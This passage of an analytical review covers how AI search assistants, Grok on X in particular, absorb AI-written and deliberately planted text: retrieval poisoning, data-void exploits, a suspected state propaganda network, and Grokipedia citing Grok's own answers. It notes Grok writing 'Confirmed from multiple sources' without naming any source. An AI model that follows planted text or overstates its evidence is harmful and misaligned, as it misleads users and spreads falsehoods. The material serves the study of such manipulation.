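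They attribute this bias to an accidental pattern in the training data. Passages that people marked as relevant were on average more fluent, and used slightly rarer words, than the rest of the collection. AI text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will rank AI text higher than it deserves.

Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the irrelevant examples in the training data. Retrievers normally learn from at least some irrelevant passages taken from the general collection. When the researchers instead used only passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, the relevant and irrelevant examples came from the same group, so the clue largely disappeared. The average preference for AI text shrank from −0.097 to −0.023, on a scale from −1 (only AI text in the top five) to 1 (only human text).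 The retriever also became worse at finding relevant passages.

This is good evidence that training can cause source bias, but the details are less settled. Fluency and rare words on their own barely correlated with the rankings. The strongest correlation was −0.033, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl also found little support for the perplexity explanation. When they compared pairs of passages, the one that the retriever's own network could predict more easily scored higher only about half the time, no better than chance. If there is an accidental clue, it must consist largely of something other than fluency, rare words or perplexity.

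Training on relevance labels does not always make retrievers favour AI text. Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on Natural Questions, a set of questions with human-written passages, and all four favoured human text on that dataset, some strongly. Xion and Nejdl leave open why training on one set of human-written passages has this effect while training on another has the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor to source bias, but not its only cause.

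Source bias could also reinforce itself slowly through training. When Xion and Nejdl trained retrievers on AI rewrites of the passages, seven of eight combinations favoured AI text, including some that had favoured human text after training on the originals. If developers train future search systems on a web that contains more AI text, those systems may rank that text higher, which would give people another reason to publish it.

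A bias in ranking need not persist when the model writes its answer. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which researchers told three models who had written each document. The models could be biased towards documents labelled as human-written when attributing their answers to sources. Posts on X carry the account name, so Grok may be able to recognise its own replies. Druck and Smith hid the web addresses of their documents, so we can't tell from their results whether a visible @grok handle would make a model rely on a post less.

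### Whether generated text deserves its rank

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that generated text might also rank high because it answers the question better. Their models wrote every document to answer the exact question later used in the search, whereas the human author of an encyclopedia article had no particular question in mind. The early rise in retrieval accuracy suggests that many of the generated documents were useful.

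The objection is at least as strong for Yu and colleagues' merged articles. A language model that checked every document against the known answers judged 66.8% of these articles correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages. Each query had 20 synthetic documents and ten originals, so 67% of the pool was synthetic. If a search had picked at random from only the correct documents, about 72% of its results would have been synthetic. The actual figure was about 80%, so accuracy could explain some of the excess over 67%. The keywords that the researchers told the model to include in the articles could explain more.

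The objection is weaker for the studies of source bias, because both versions of a passage have the same meaning. It also can't easily explain why further training reverses a retriever's preference between the same two sets of passages. But a paired test is little guide to the size of the effect in a real search, where documents differ in many other ways. Generated text probably dominates the closed-loop experiments mainly because it closely fits the question, with source bias adding to its advantage.

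However, removing source bias would weaken the loop without breaking it, because search measures how well a document matches a question, and a false answer can match perfectly. On Tuesday, the false reply that the Eastmere bridge failed an inspection in 2023 matches "did the bridge fail an inspection?" more closely than the council's full list of inspections from that year. If nobody inspected the bridge, there may be no document that says so directly. Even an unbiased search would put the false reply first.

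### How much AI text there is to find

The experiments used high levels of contamination. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for AI detectors' mistakes, partly by running the detectors on pages from before ChatGPT. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

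AI text is unevenly spread, as Visokay and colleagues show:

- 32.8% of pages only in English contained it, compared with 17% of pages with no English.
- On the websites with the fewest important links from other sites, the share was 27.5%, but on the best-connected sites it was 11.6%.
- On .com sites the share was 29.5%, and on .gov sites it was 5.8%.

The lowest level of contamination in Yu and colleagues' table, 33%, is close to the figure for English-language pages, and the highest is about twice that. But their pool held only the candidates for a single query, so these levels are better compared with what assistants actually retrieve than with the average web page. The difference matters because a small share of a collection can dominate the results. Chen and colleagues' first five answers per question were a tiny part of their collection, yet they filled most of the top places under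 several retrievers.

Estimates of how many of the sources cited by AI assistants are AI-written vary widely. Druck and Smith classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-written, and 42.7% of those it cited in June. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-written. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot.

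The gap between the two studies probably has more to do with their different questions than with their different detectors. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tried both detectors on 105 articles from sites known for AI-written content, each missed about 30% of them. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for the best product, business or place, and marketers have an incentive to fill the web with articles that answer these. In June, 45.8% of the pages cited for such comparisons were AI-written, against 27.5% for requests for advice. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, by contrast, government websites were among the most frequently cited sources.

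All these figures both overcount and undercount the text that matters for a feedback loop. They include text by any AI system, although in Druck and Smith's simulations AI-written pages had no special influence unless the model that read them had also written them. They omit articles that people wrote themselves using facts from an assistant, as the local news site did in the Eastmere example. Estimates for the web also don't carry over to X, because Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and a standard post on X has at most 280.

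## Experiments on deliberate manipulation

In most of the experiments above, nobody was trying to plant a particular answer. To plant one, someone has to write text that the search returns, and the model's answer then has to follow that text over everything else the model has read and what it learned in training. Tay's users and the scammers behind the malicious links on X put their text directly in front of an assistant, but in most of the tests below, the assistant had to find the text by searching.

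### Planted documents

The simplest tests use a collection that the researchers control. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou and colleagues planted five documents for each question they targeted, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, according to *TRIS* (2026), a later paper on defences. Five documents can be a tiny fraction of the collection and still work, because the model reads only the few documents that the search returns, and these five were written for a question known in advance. Untargeted falsehoods, such as Yu and colleagues' clickbait, are much less effective.

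Hal Triedman, a researcher at Cornell Tech, and two colleagues studied deep-research agents, which search many pages and compile a report. According to Indicator, these agents often relied on the same few Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a topic, however the user phrased the question. After the researchers added as few as 13 words to one of those pages, the agents recommended things that do not exist, such as a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin.

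*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that models with search often answer from snippets, the short extracts in a list of results, without opening the pages. A standard post on X is about as short as a snippet, so the model would probably see all of it. But if the post links to an article, the model might see the headline and miss a correction further down in the article.

### False pages on the live web

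In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. His article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking within about a day. Claude did not repeat it, according to Futurism. The other chatbots occasionally noted that the page might be a joke, until Germain added a line saying it was not.

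In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted web pages show up in AI assistants' answers. They set up 56 data voids, which are search terms or questions with little reliable coverage, and published one page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Content from the planted page, or at least a link to it, appeared in 31% of the answers, or 42.3% when the researchers left out the least visible websites.

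The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used, so about 22% of all answers contained planted content and no warning. Sceptical questions lowered the manipulation's success rate only slightly. No chatbot was clearly safer than the others, though the test was too small to rule out modest differences.

Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has already persuaded the user to look up an invented product by name, such as a food supplement, so all their questions contained the planted terms. A question about supplements in general might never have led to the planted page. That assumption is easy to meet on X, where users tag Grok under the post that makes the claim.

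One person could write each of these pages, but groups also try to manipulate AI systems. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, described a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding them false information. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The community's size doesn't reliably indicate how many posts this took, and Germain's test suggests it may have been very few.

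### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be written more for chatbots than for people, a tactic called LLM grooming. A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers (Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025)).

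*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputed this interpretation. It reported a test from April 2025 in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok were asked 13 questions, repeated in two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the citations came with a caution, though about a third treated the site as one side in conflicting reports.

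Almost all the citations were in answers about obscure details that closely matched Pravda stories. The paper concludes that chatbots use these sites when they find little else, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming. It also criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

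The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes enough stories about obscure subjects will fill data voids, whether or not its text enters a model's training data. The dispute matters more for how often ordinary users come across the claims. Under the second explanation, they rarely do. But the low figures come from repeated tests of only 13 questions. Ten of these either came from NewsGuard or closely matched Pravda stories, and even for those ten, only about one answer in nine cited a Pravda site.

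Later audits produced very different rates because they asked different questions and counted different things. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects with no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of their answers, respectively.

Those figures include careful answers. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation, arguably the best answer available. Mistral answered the question eight times, sometimes stating the capture as fact and once finding no evidence for it. Overall, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

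NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used false stories from Russia, China and Iran that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. Six chatbots, including Grok, debunked them about three quarters of the time. NPR also put the same questions to ordinary search engines, a comparison most audits lack. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

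The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a single Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, as InternetUA reported in *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31% used the claims without naming the source. In a feedback loop, these unattributed answers may matter as much as the supportive ones, because readers who later find a claim in several places can't tell that it has one origin.

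### Why obscure questions and breaking news are easiest to manipulate

An assistant that reads the ten best matches for a question may see none of three false articles if two hundred accurate ones also answer it. If there is only one accurate article, the false ones will probably outnumber it in what the assistant reads. Euronews (2025) reported a case of this kind, in which six chatbots stated as fact that a Moldovan politician had compared his compatriots to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated news report with an AI-generated recording of his voice. Several of the chatbots linked to Pravda sites.

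A campaign can also use deliberate circular reporting to make a data void look well covered. Lawfare describes how false stories spread across fringe websites until an AI system finds them in many places.

A question can be obscure even when its subject is famous. Thousands of journalists write about Trump, but they have no reason to write that he has not died of rabies. Mainstream outlets likewise had no reason to report that Russia had not taken Volnoye. A false claim that an event happened often has no source directly contradicting it until someone debunks it.

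Breaking news creates the same shortage for a few hours or days. Guerra and colleagues cite the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, when false posts blamed left-wing groups before officials had released any information. Searches peak while little is known, and search engines favour recent pages, which at that point are mostly rumours. An assistant that replies within a minute or so will often answer before a reliable account exists.

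An AI assistant could decline to answer, as many chatbots used to. NewsGuard found false information in 18% of chatbots' answers on news topics in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Part of the rise is probably because most of the chatbots still refused most questions about news and politics in 2024. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little more than 28% of the time.

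*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. Most of these sources were openly Russian state media and institutions, and only 1% were from the Pravda network. The state media and institutions appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a scarcity of other sources does not fully explain why the assistants cited them. The answers were generally factual, so citing these sources did not usually mean repeating falsehoods, but the answers rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state.

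The supply of sources in the user's language therefore matters too. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an audit in which chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Together with the deep-research experiment, this suggests that a model is easier to manipulate when it reads few independent texts for a question, even though there may be many others that the search does not return.

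### How large a committed minority has to be

On a well-covered subject, one page is less likely to be enough, and the number of people who push a claim should matter more. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of AI agents that played a simple game. In each round, two agents each chose one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few rounds. In most groups, all the agents eventually settled on the same letter without being told to agree as a group.

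The researchers then started with groups whose agents all chose the same letter and added agents that always chose the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest switched. The number required depended on the model. It also depended on the starting letter, because groups that began without a convention settled on one letter (the stronger convention) more often than the other.

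| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker convention | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker convention on their own. In experiments with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite, the threshold was about 25%. Their own results don't support a single figure for language models, because the threshold ranged from zero to two thirds even in this very simple game.

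These percentages are weak evidence of how many accounts it takes to mislead Grok. The agents scored points for agreeing, and neither letter was true or false. An assistant answering a question about a bridge has some reason to prefer the better-supported answer, even if it judges the support badly. Grok is also a single model that reads many people's posts, not a population of agents that can be converted one at a time. The experiment more closely resembles a network where AI agents mostly talk to each other.

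It does show that a small push can succeed if the model already tends towards the new answer, and that a group may keep an answer simply because everyone has been giving it. The second effect resembles the tipping point in the small model of the retrieval loop.

### What the loop adds to a planted text

Chen and colleagues added planted text to the retrieval loop in a variant of their ten-round experiment. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and had five language models each write a document supporting it. Depending on the test set, only 48% to 64% of the documents contained and supported the wrong answer. These documents replaced the ordinary answers that had started the original loop. The loop then ran as before, with no further planted documents.

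On two of the four test sets, the planted answers outnumbered the correct ones. The number of correct answers recovered only slightly in later rounds. Keyword ranking was the most resistant search method, with planted documents taking 18% to 47% of the top five places, compared with 49% to 74% under three neural retrievers.

Yu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with clickbait, which got past keyword ranking but not past a language model, so neither kind of search is safer against every kind of false text. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues' false documents answered the question directly and the clickbait did not.

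The planted claims therefore persisted after the attacker's last contribution. But the original false documents stayed in the collection for all ten rounds, and they might have kept misleading the models even if no answers had been fed back into it. Isolating the loop's effect would have required a second run with the same planted documents but without feeding answers back.

*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) came closer to this comparison and used newer models. Four models wrote short articles over five rounds from outside material in which false accounts outnumbered correct ones three to one. From the third round, one set of writers also received the previous round's articles, while the other received extra outside material in the same ratio.

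By the last round, the complete false claim appeared in seven more articles (7.29 percentage points) when earlier articles were fed back than when they were not, but eight fewer articles endorsed it (8.33 points). There were 96 articles in each condition, and the effects varied between facts and models.

The returning articles seem to have kept the claim circulating in a hedged form. This matters for Grok because even a hedged reply can turn up in later searches. The reply "some users say the mayor's brother built the bridge" doesn't endorse the claim, but it matches a search for who built the bridge. An audit that counts only endorsements would not record the reply as harmful.

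Liu also removed the specific false details from the returning articles, but the models repeated the errors about as often as before on the main set of facts. They could still find those details in false accounts arriving from outside. The loop may add little as long as an attacker keeps posting. It could matter much more after the attacker stops, but Liu did not test that case.

On a public platform, readers can also mistake the assistant's reply for new evidence. In the earlier calculation, one report brought a claim's odds to three to four, so it was still probably false. Ten coordinated accounts should also count as one report. If Grok only repeats what they posted, but a reader counts its reply as a second, independent source, the reader's odds become nine to four and the claim looks probably true.

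Unlike the planted posts, the reply comes from an account that the attackers don't control, so a check for suspicious accounts will not catch it. It also stays up if the platform deletes the attackers' accounts.

No published experiment appears to have tested this last step on a live platform. Germain planted text on the real web, as did Guerra and colleagues, but both studies measured only the first answers. Liu fed the answers back in, as did Chen and colleagues, but only in simulations. Fabian Stelzer's made-up keyword showed that a planted post on X could change what Grok 3 wrote, but not that the reply then influenced later ones. The surname episode completed the loop, but it was unplanned and had no comparison without Grok's earlier posts.

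Researchers could fill this gap by testing the assistant with harmless invented claims. They would ask it in public about a random half of the claims, delete their own posts, and later ask about all the claims from unrelated accounts. If the assistant repeated more of the claims it had answered in public than of the others, its public replies had helped those claims persist.

Such a test would have to be kept secret until it was over, because publicity would fill the gap in information that the test relies on. A comment from 25 February 2026 under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes Grok's answer to a question about the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Grok named Germain, but called him "self-proclaimed" and said he had made up the claim to test chatbots.

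## Measurements of Grok's replies and of Grokipedia's sources

Researchers have measured several parts of the loop on X separately, but nobody has publicly followed an invented claim all the way around it. Some have collected hundreds of thousands of Grok's replies to find out what people ask, how often Grok is right, whether it names its sources and how many people see the answers. Others have counted how often Grok's text appears as a source in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes. All worked from outside the company, so they could study what Grok published but not what it had read.

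### What people ask

Bobek and colleagues used a language model to sort 169,137 requests to Grok from March to May 2025 by purpose. Users most often asked for information (36.6% of requests), and in 17.8% they asked Grok to verify a claim. In 12.5% they sought a debate, for instance by asking who was right, and 9.9% were jokes. Politics was the most common subject, slightly ahead of entertainment.

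Since 79.8% of the requests were replies in existing threads, Grok usually receives other people's claims along with the question. The median request came about five hours after the thread began. Grok answered within minutes of a request, but people had often been replying for hours by then, which reduces the advantage of its speed.

Most users in the sample (76.8%) asked Grok only once. Someone trying to manipulate Grok could therefore have ten accounts each ask one question about the same person, and the accounts would look like ordinary users.

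Some people may tag Grok because it is safer than correcting a stranger themselves. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that they made through Grok. Within a day, 36 of the self-written corrections had drawn a personal attack on the user, but none of the corrections made through Grok had. The study did not count insults aimed at Grok, and people who tag Grok may differ from those who write their own corrections. If the difference is real, it gives people a reason to let Grok write corrections they would otherwise have written themselves, which raises Grok's share of the posts on disputed subjects.

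In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants. Bobek and colleagues' figure for verification is higher, perhaps because they included other languages and defined the category differently. Indicator, which reported on an early version of the paper, noted that "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

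People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Grok's fact-checks therefore cover the posts that certain users doubt, not a random sample of posts on X.

Demand was still high in early 2026. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of replies from January and February that tagged Grok and contained one of a few phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day from those phrases alone. A language model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question. But Grok usually replies publicly even when a user tags it only to mock someone, and later searches can find that reply.

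### How often Grok is right

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, and the results changed between versions of their paper. In the February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a September version that used 188 posts, in which those rates were 57.9% and 59.3%.

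The gap therefore shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, partly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less on the larger sample. In the later version, Grok disagreed with a fact-checker only slightly more often than another fact-checker did. Bobek and colleagues quote the older 54.5% without the matching rate between fact-checkers, which makes Grok look worse than it should.

The 57.9% agreement rate leaves disagreement on 42.1% of posts, many of which are probably partly true or lack context, so Grok was not necessarily wrong about them. When both Grok and Perplexity had rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false. In the remaining third, at least one gave a rating in between.

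Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok accessed through xAI's developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public account on X did. Tests of the model alone may therefore overestimate the accuracy of its replies on X. The account's instructions, the thread context and its use of search could each explain the difference.

Of 24,439 posts that Grok answered questions about in Wack and Warren's data, it judged 40% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20% and declined to judge 2.1%. Wack and Warren asked a Perplexity model to check a sample of these posts. Where it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This agreement supports Grok's verdicts less strongly than a human check would, because both systems search the web and may have relied on the same pages. Perplexity might even have found text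 that originated with Grok.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the Israel-Iran war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during this year's conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material, but in other cases answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, including Factnameh.

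Conflicting answers are a particular problem in a feedback loop. If Grok tells one user that a video is genuine and another that it is old footage, both answers remain on X, and a later answer may depend on which one the search finds. The search can also find a correct answer that names a fact-checker, which gives readers a way to check the claim.

Grok's answers can also change what people believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks affected the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions differed by party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok's credibility can therefore amplify claims in practice, though how strongly depends on the reader's politics.

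### Answers without traceable sources

Wack and Warren counted an answer as naming or linking a source even if it only mentioned an institution, so their figure of 30.4% is generous. Another 9.8% of answers offered no evidence, not even a vague reference to reports or searches.

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a user asked Grok about the black market for guns in Ontario after a mass shooting at a Toronto pub. Grok said in part that "data from X" showed users discussing a police crackdown and continuing demand. These data were other people's posts, and a reader had no way to find them or judge whether the people who wrote them knew anything about the subject.

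In the other conversation, a user asked which judges had refused to release sealed documents about Jeffrey Epstein. Grok named two and mentioned an unnamed third in Florida. The user replied that this was Robin Rosenberg, an Obama appointee. Grok thanked the user, wrote "Confirmed from multiple sources" and repeated the information with some extra detail, but named none of the sources. Grok may have looked the judge up, but it could have written the same sentence if it had only repeated the user's post, so readers can't tell from the word "confirmed" whether they have one source or several.

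### What a median of 44 views leaves out

The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had only 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. They conclude that usually only the person who asked reads the answer. This is probably close to the truth for a typical reply, and it is a good reason not to assume that every error by Grok reaches many people.

A median doesn't describe the few replies that spread widely. Migliarini and colleagues collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. Their averages exclude the first post of each thread, which usually gets far more attention than the rest.

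| Average per post | Grok | People in the same threads |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 38.8 | 54.5 |
| Reposts | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| Replies | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| Quote posts | 0.68 | 0.55 |

An average of 38.8 likes is compatible with a median of zero if a few replies receive most of the likes. For example, 99 replies with no likes and one with 3,880 have this average. The two samples differ, and Migliarini and colleagues warn that theirs may contain too many busy or controversial threads. But a difference this large is hard to explain unless some of Grok's replies reach big audiences.

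Within the same conversation, Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. Grok's posts may have been quoted slightly more often, though the margins of error overlap. A quote post shows Grok's answer to the followers of the person who quoted it, many of whom never saw the original thread. Screenshots do the same, but these figures exclude them because their views count towards the post that contains the screenshot.

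Replies with few views each can still have many in total. Renault and colleagues' figures imply about 22 million interactions with Grok and Perplexity in eight months. If each interaction produced one reply, and half of the replies had at least 44 views, the replies had at least 480 million views in total. This estimate is rough because some requests went unanswered and the 44-view median comes from Grok's first months on X.

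A plain keyword search could return a Grok reply that nobody has read, because it only has to match words. A search restricted to posts with at least 100 likes, like the one in xAI's published example, would exclude the median reply. Popularity has no effect in thread context, because the model receives a post based on its position in the conversation.

### Earlier replies in the same thread

Migliarini and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how often Grok reads its own earlier replies in a thread. They flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, or 0.09% of the total, which implies about 400,000 replies, slightly more than two per thread. The average thread had six posts. If Grok wrote the last one, it had also written roughly one of the five above it.

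Most threads are simpler than this average. The most common length was three posts, enough for a claim, a question and an answer, but not for an earlier reply by Grok. The longest threads ran to about 4,000 posts. Grok therefore sees its own text mainly in long exchanges, such as the one about Hollywood that became more hostile with each question.

A single popular post can also attract many requests to Grok. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* counted 434 replies that tagged Grok under one post by Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, about the protests in Los Angeles. Nearly 68% of these replies asked Grok to check the pictures or sought related information. If Grok answered half of the 434 replies, it added over 200 posts on much the same subject. Many of these answers would not appear together in thread context, because they belong to different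 branches of the conversation, but a search could find them together.

The toxic replies give some indication of how the thread affects Grok's style. The researchers read all 366 and found that in most of them, Grok was playing a character at a user's request or copying a user's aggressive language. When one user swore at it, Grok correctly explained why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water, in a reply full of profanity.

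Copying of this kind seems to be rare, but the 0.09% figure is a lower limit. The sample covers July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, yet the toxicity-detection software found no identity attacks in it. X had deleted many of those replies, and the researchers acknowledge that such removals would make their rate too low.

### Grok as a source for Grokipedia

The best-measured case of Grok's output being reused as a source is in Grokipedia, which xAI launched on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) copied 883,858 Grokipedia articles within three days, almost the entire site. They found 232 citations of posts by @grok and 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users had shared publicly on X. They found no citations of @grok in Wikipedia.

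One of these links supports a sentence in the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. The steps were as follows:

1. A user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt.
2. Grok wrote a long answer and concluded that the dirt was "some solid, some speculative".
3. The conversation became available through a public link.
4. Grokipedia cited the link in the first section of its article, for the statement that Verhofstadt had governed in the aftermath of a food contamination scandal in 1999, which had damaged trust in Belgian institutions.

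The sentence is mild, and Grokipedia added that Verhofstadt's government had focused on recovery. The problem is the sentence's source, which is an answer Grok wrote for a user who had asked only for damaging material. The answer was not meant to be a balanced account of his career. Grok had also warned that part of it was speculative, but Grokipedia's sentence omits the warning. A reader would have to open the citation to learn that the source was another Grok answer.

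Triedman and Mantzarlis describe this as possible "LLM auto-citogenesis". *Citogenesis*, a term from the web comic xkcd, is circular reporting that starts on Wikipedia, as with the Brazilian aardvark. Here one family of models can supply both the claim and the encyclopedia article. A user could also try to manipulate Grokipedia by asking Grok leading questions and sharing the answers in the hope that Grokipedia will cite them. Triedman and Mantzarlis report no case of anyone doing this on purpose.

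The citation doesn't prove that the conversation influenced the article. Grok could have written the sentence from its training data or from other pages and then attached a link that seemed to support it. Only a record of how the system produced the article could show which happened.

The 1,282 citations of Grok make up roughly one in 35,000 of Grokipedia's citations, based on a total of about 44 million implied by other figures in the paper. Posts by @grok account for less than 1% of Grokipedia's more than 40,000 citations of X. Most of the other citations of X lead to posts by people, some of whom may have been repeating Grok.

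However, citations don't reliably show where Grokipedia gets its text. More than half of its articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, but the whole site cited Wikipedia and its sister projects only 445 times. An article on an Indian power station had no such notice, though it copied Wikipedia's wording, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". If Grokipedia can take text from Wikipedia without citing it, it could also take claims from Grok's earlier answers without citing them, and counting citations would not detect this.

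### Grokipedia as a source for itself

By September 2026 Grokipedia was also citing its own pages. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised October 2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles on 1,000 of the subjects that Wikipedia's editors had revised most often. It found 269 citations of grokipedia.com in 29 Grokipedia articles, including those on Iran and Israel. These were about 0.1% of all citations in the sample.

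These citations may have become more common since the launch, but the evidence is weak. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found none in 69 articles from November 2025. If 2.9% of articles had contained them then, as in the later sample, 69 typical articles would still have had about a 13% chance of containing none.

A link from one encyclopedia article to another adds evidence only if the second article has an outside source. A chain of citations that stays within Grokipedia leads readers only to more text by Grok. Links between articles can still be useful in other ways, and Wikipedia has many of them.

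Grokipedia's other sources also affect how easily posts can enter its articles. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified 6.6% of its citations as user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, compared with 1.4% of Wikipedia's. Academic sources made up 9.9% of citations on Grokipedia and 26.7% on Wikipedia. The study compared types of source and did not test whether the articles were accurate. Grokipedia does not publish enough about how it finds sources to show why it cites proportionally more user-generated content.

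Grokipedia may also influence what people write elsewhere. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies by Leung and Strumpf, who found that biographies with a counterpart on Grokipedia later received more human edits. The increase was greater where the two versions differed more. The number of edits doesn't show whether editors were adding material from Grokipedia or making their own improvements. Since developers train models on Wikipedia, either kind of edit could eventually become part of a training loop.

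### From Grokipedia to ChatGPT

Text from Grokipedia also reaches assistants unconnected to xAI. In January 2026 the Guardian asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, just over a dozen questions and found nine citations of Grokipedia. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, one answer used it for claims about links between the Iranian government and the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell. Another question concerned Richard Evans, a British historian who had served as an expert witness.

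MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* notes that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in answers to obscure or technical questions, but not in answers about the HIV/AIDS epidemic or the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Similarly, chatbots mostly cited the Pravda network's sites when few other sources were available. An encyclopedia with long articles on hundreds of thousands of subjects can fill many such gaps, even if nobody designed it to influence other chatbots.

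The Guardian's test, in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times across about a dozen questions, shows that ChatGPT's search could find the site and that the model would use it as a source. It does not show how often ordinary users encounter Grokipedia, because the Guardian chose the questions and tested only a few. OpenAI responded that its model draws on many public sources and that safety filters limit harmful links, according to Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics*. Such filters would do little against a mundane factual error on an otherwise harmless page.

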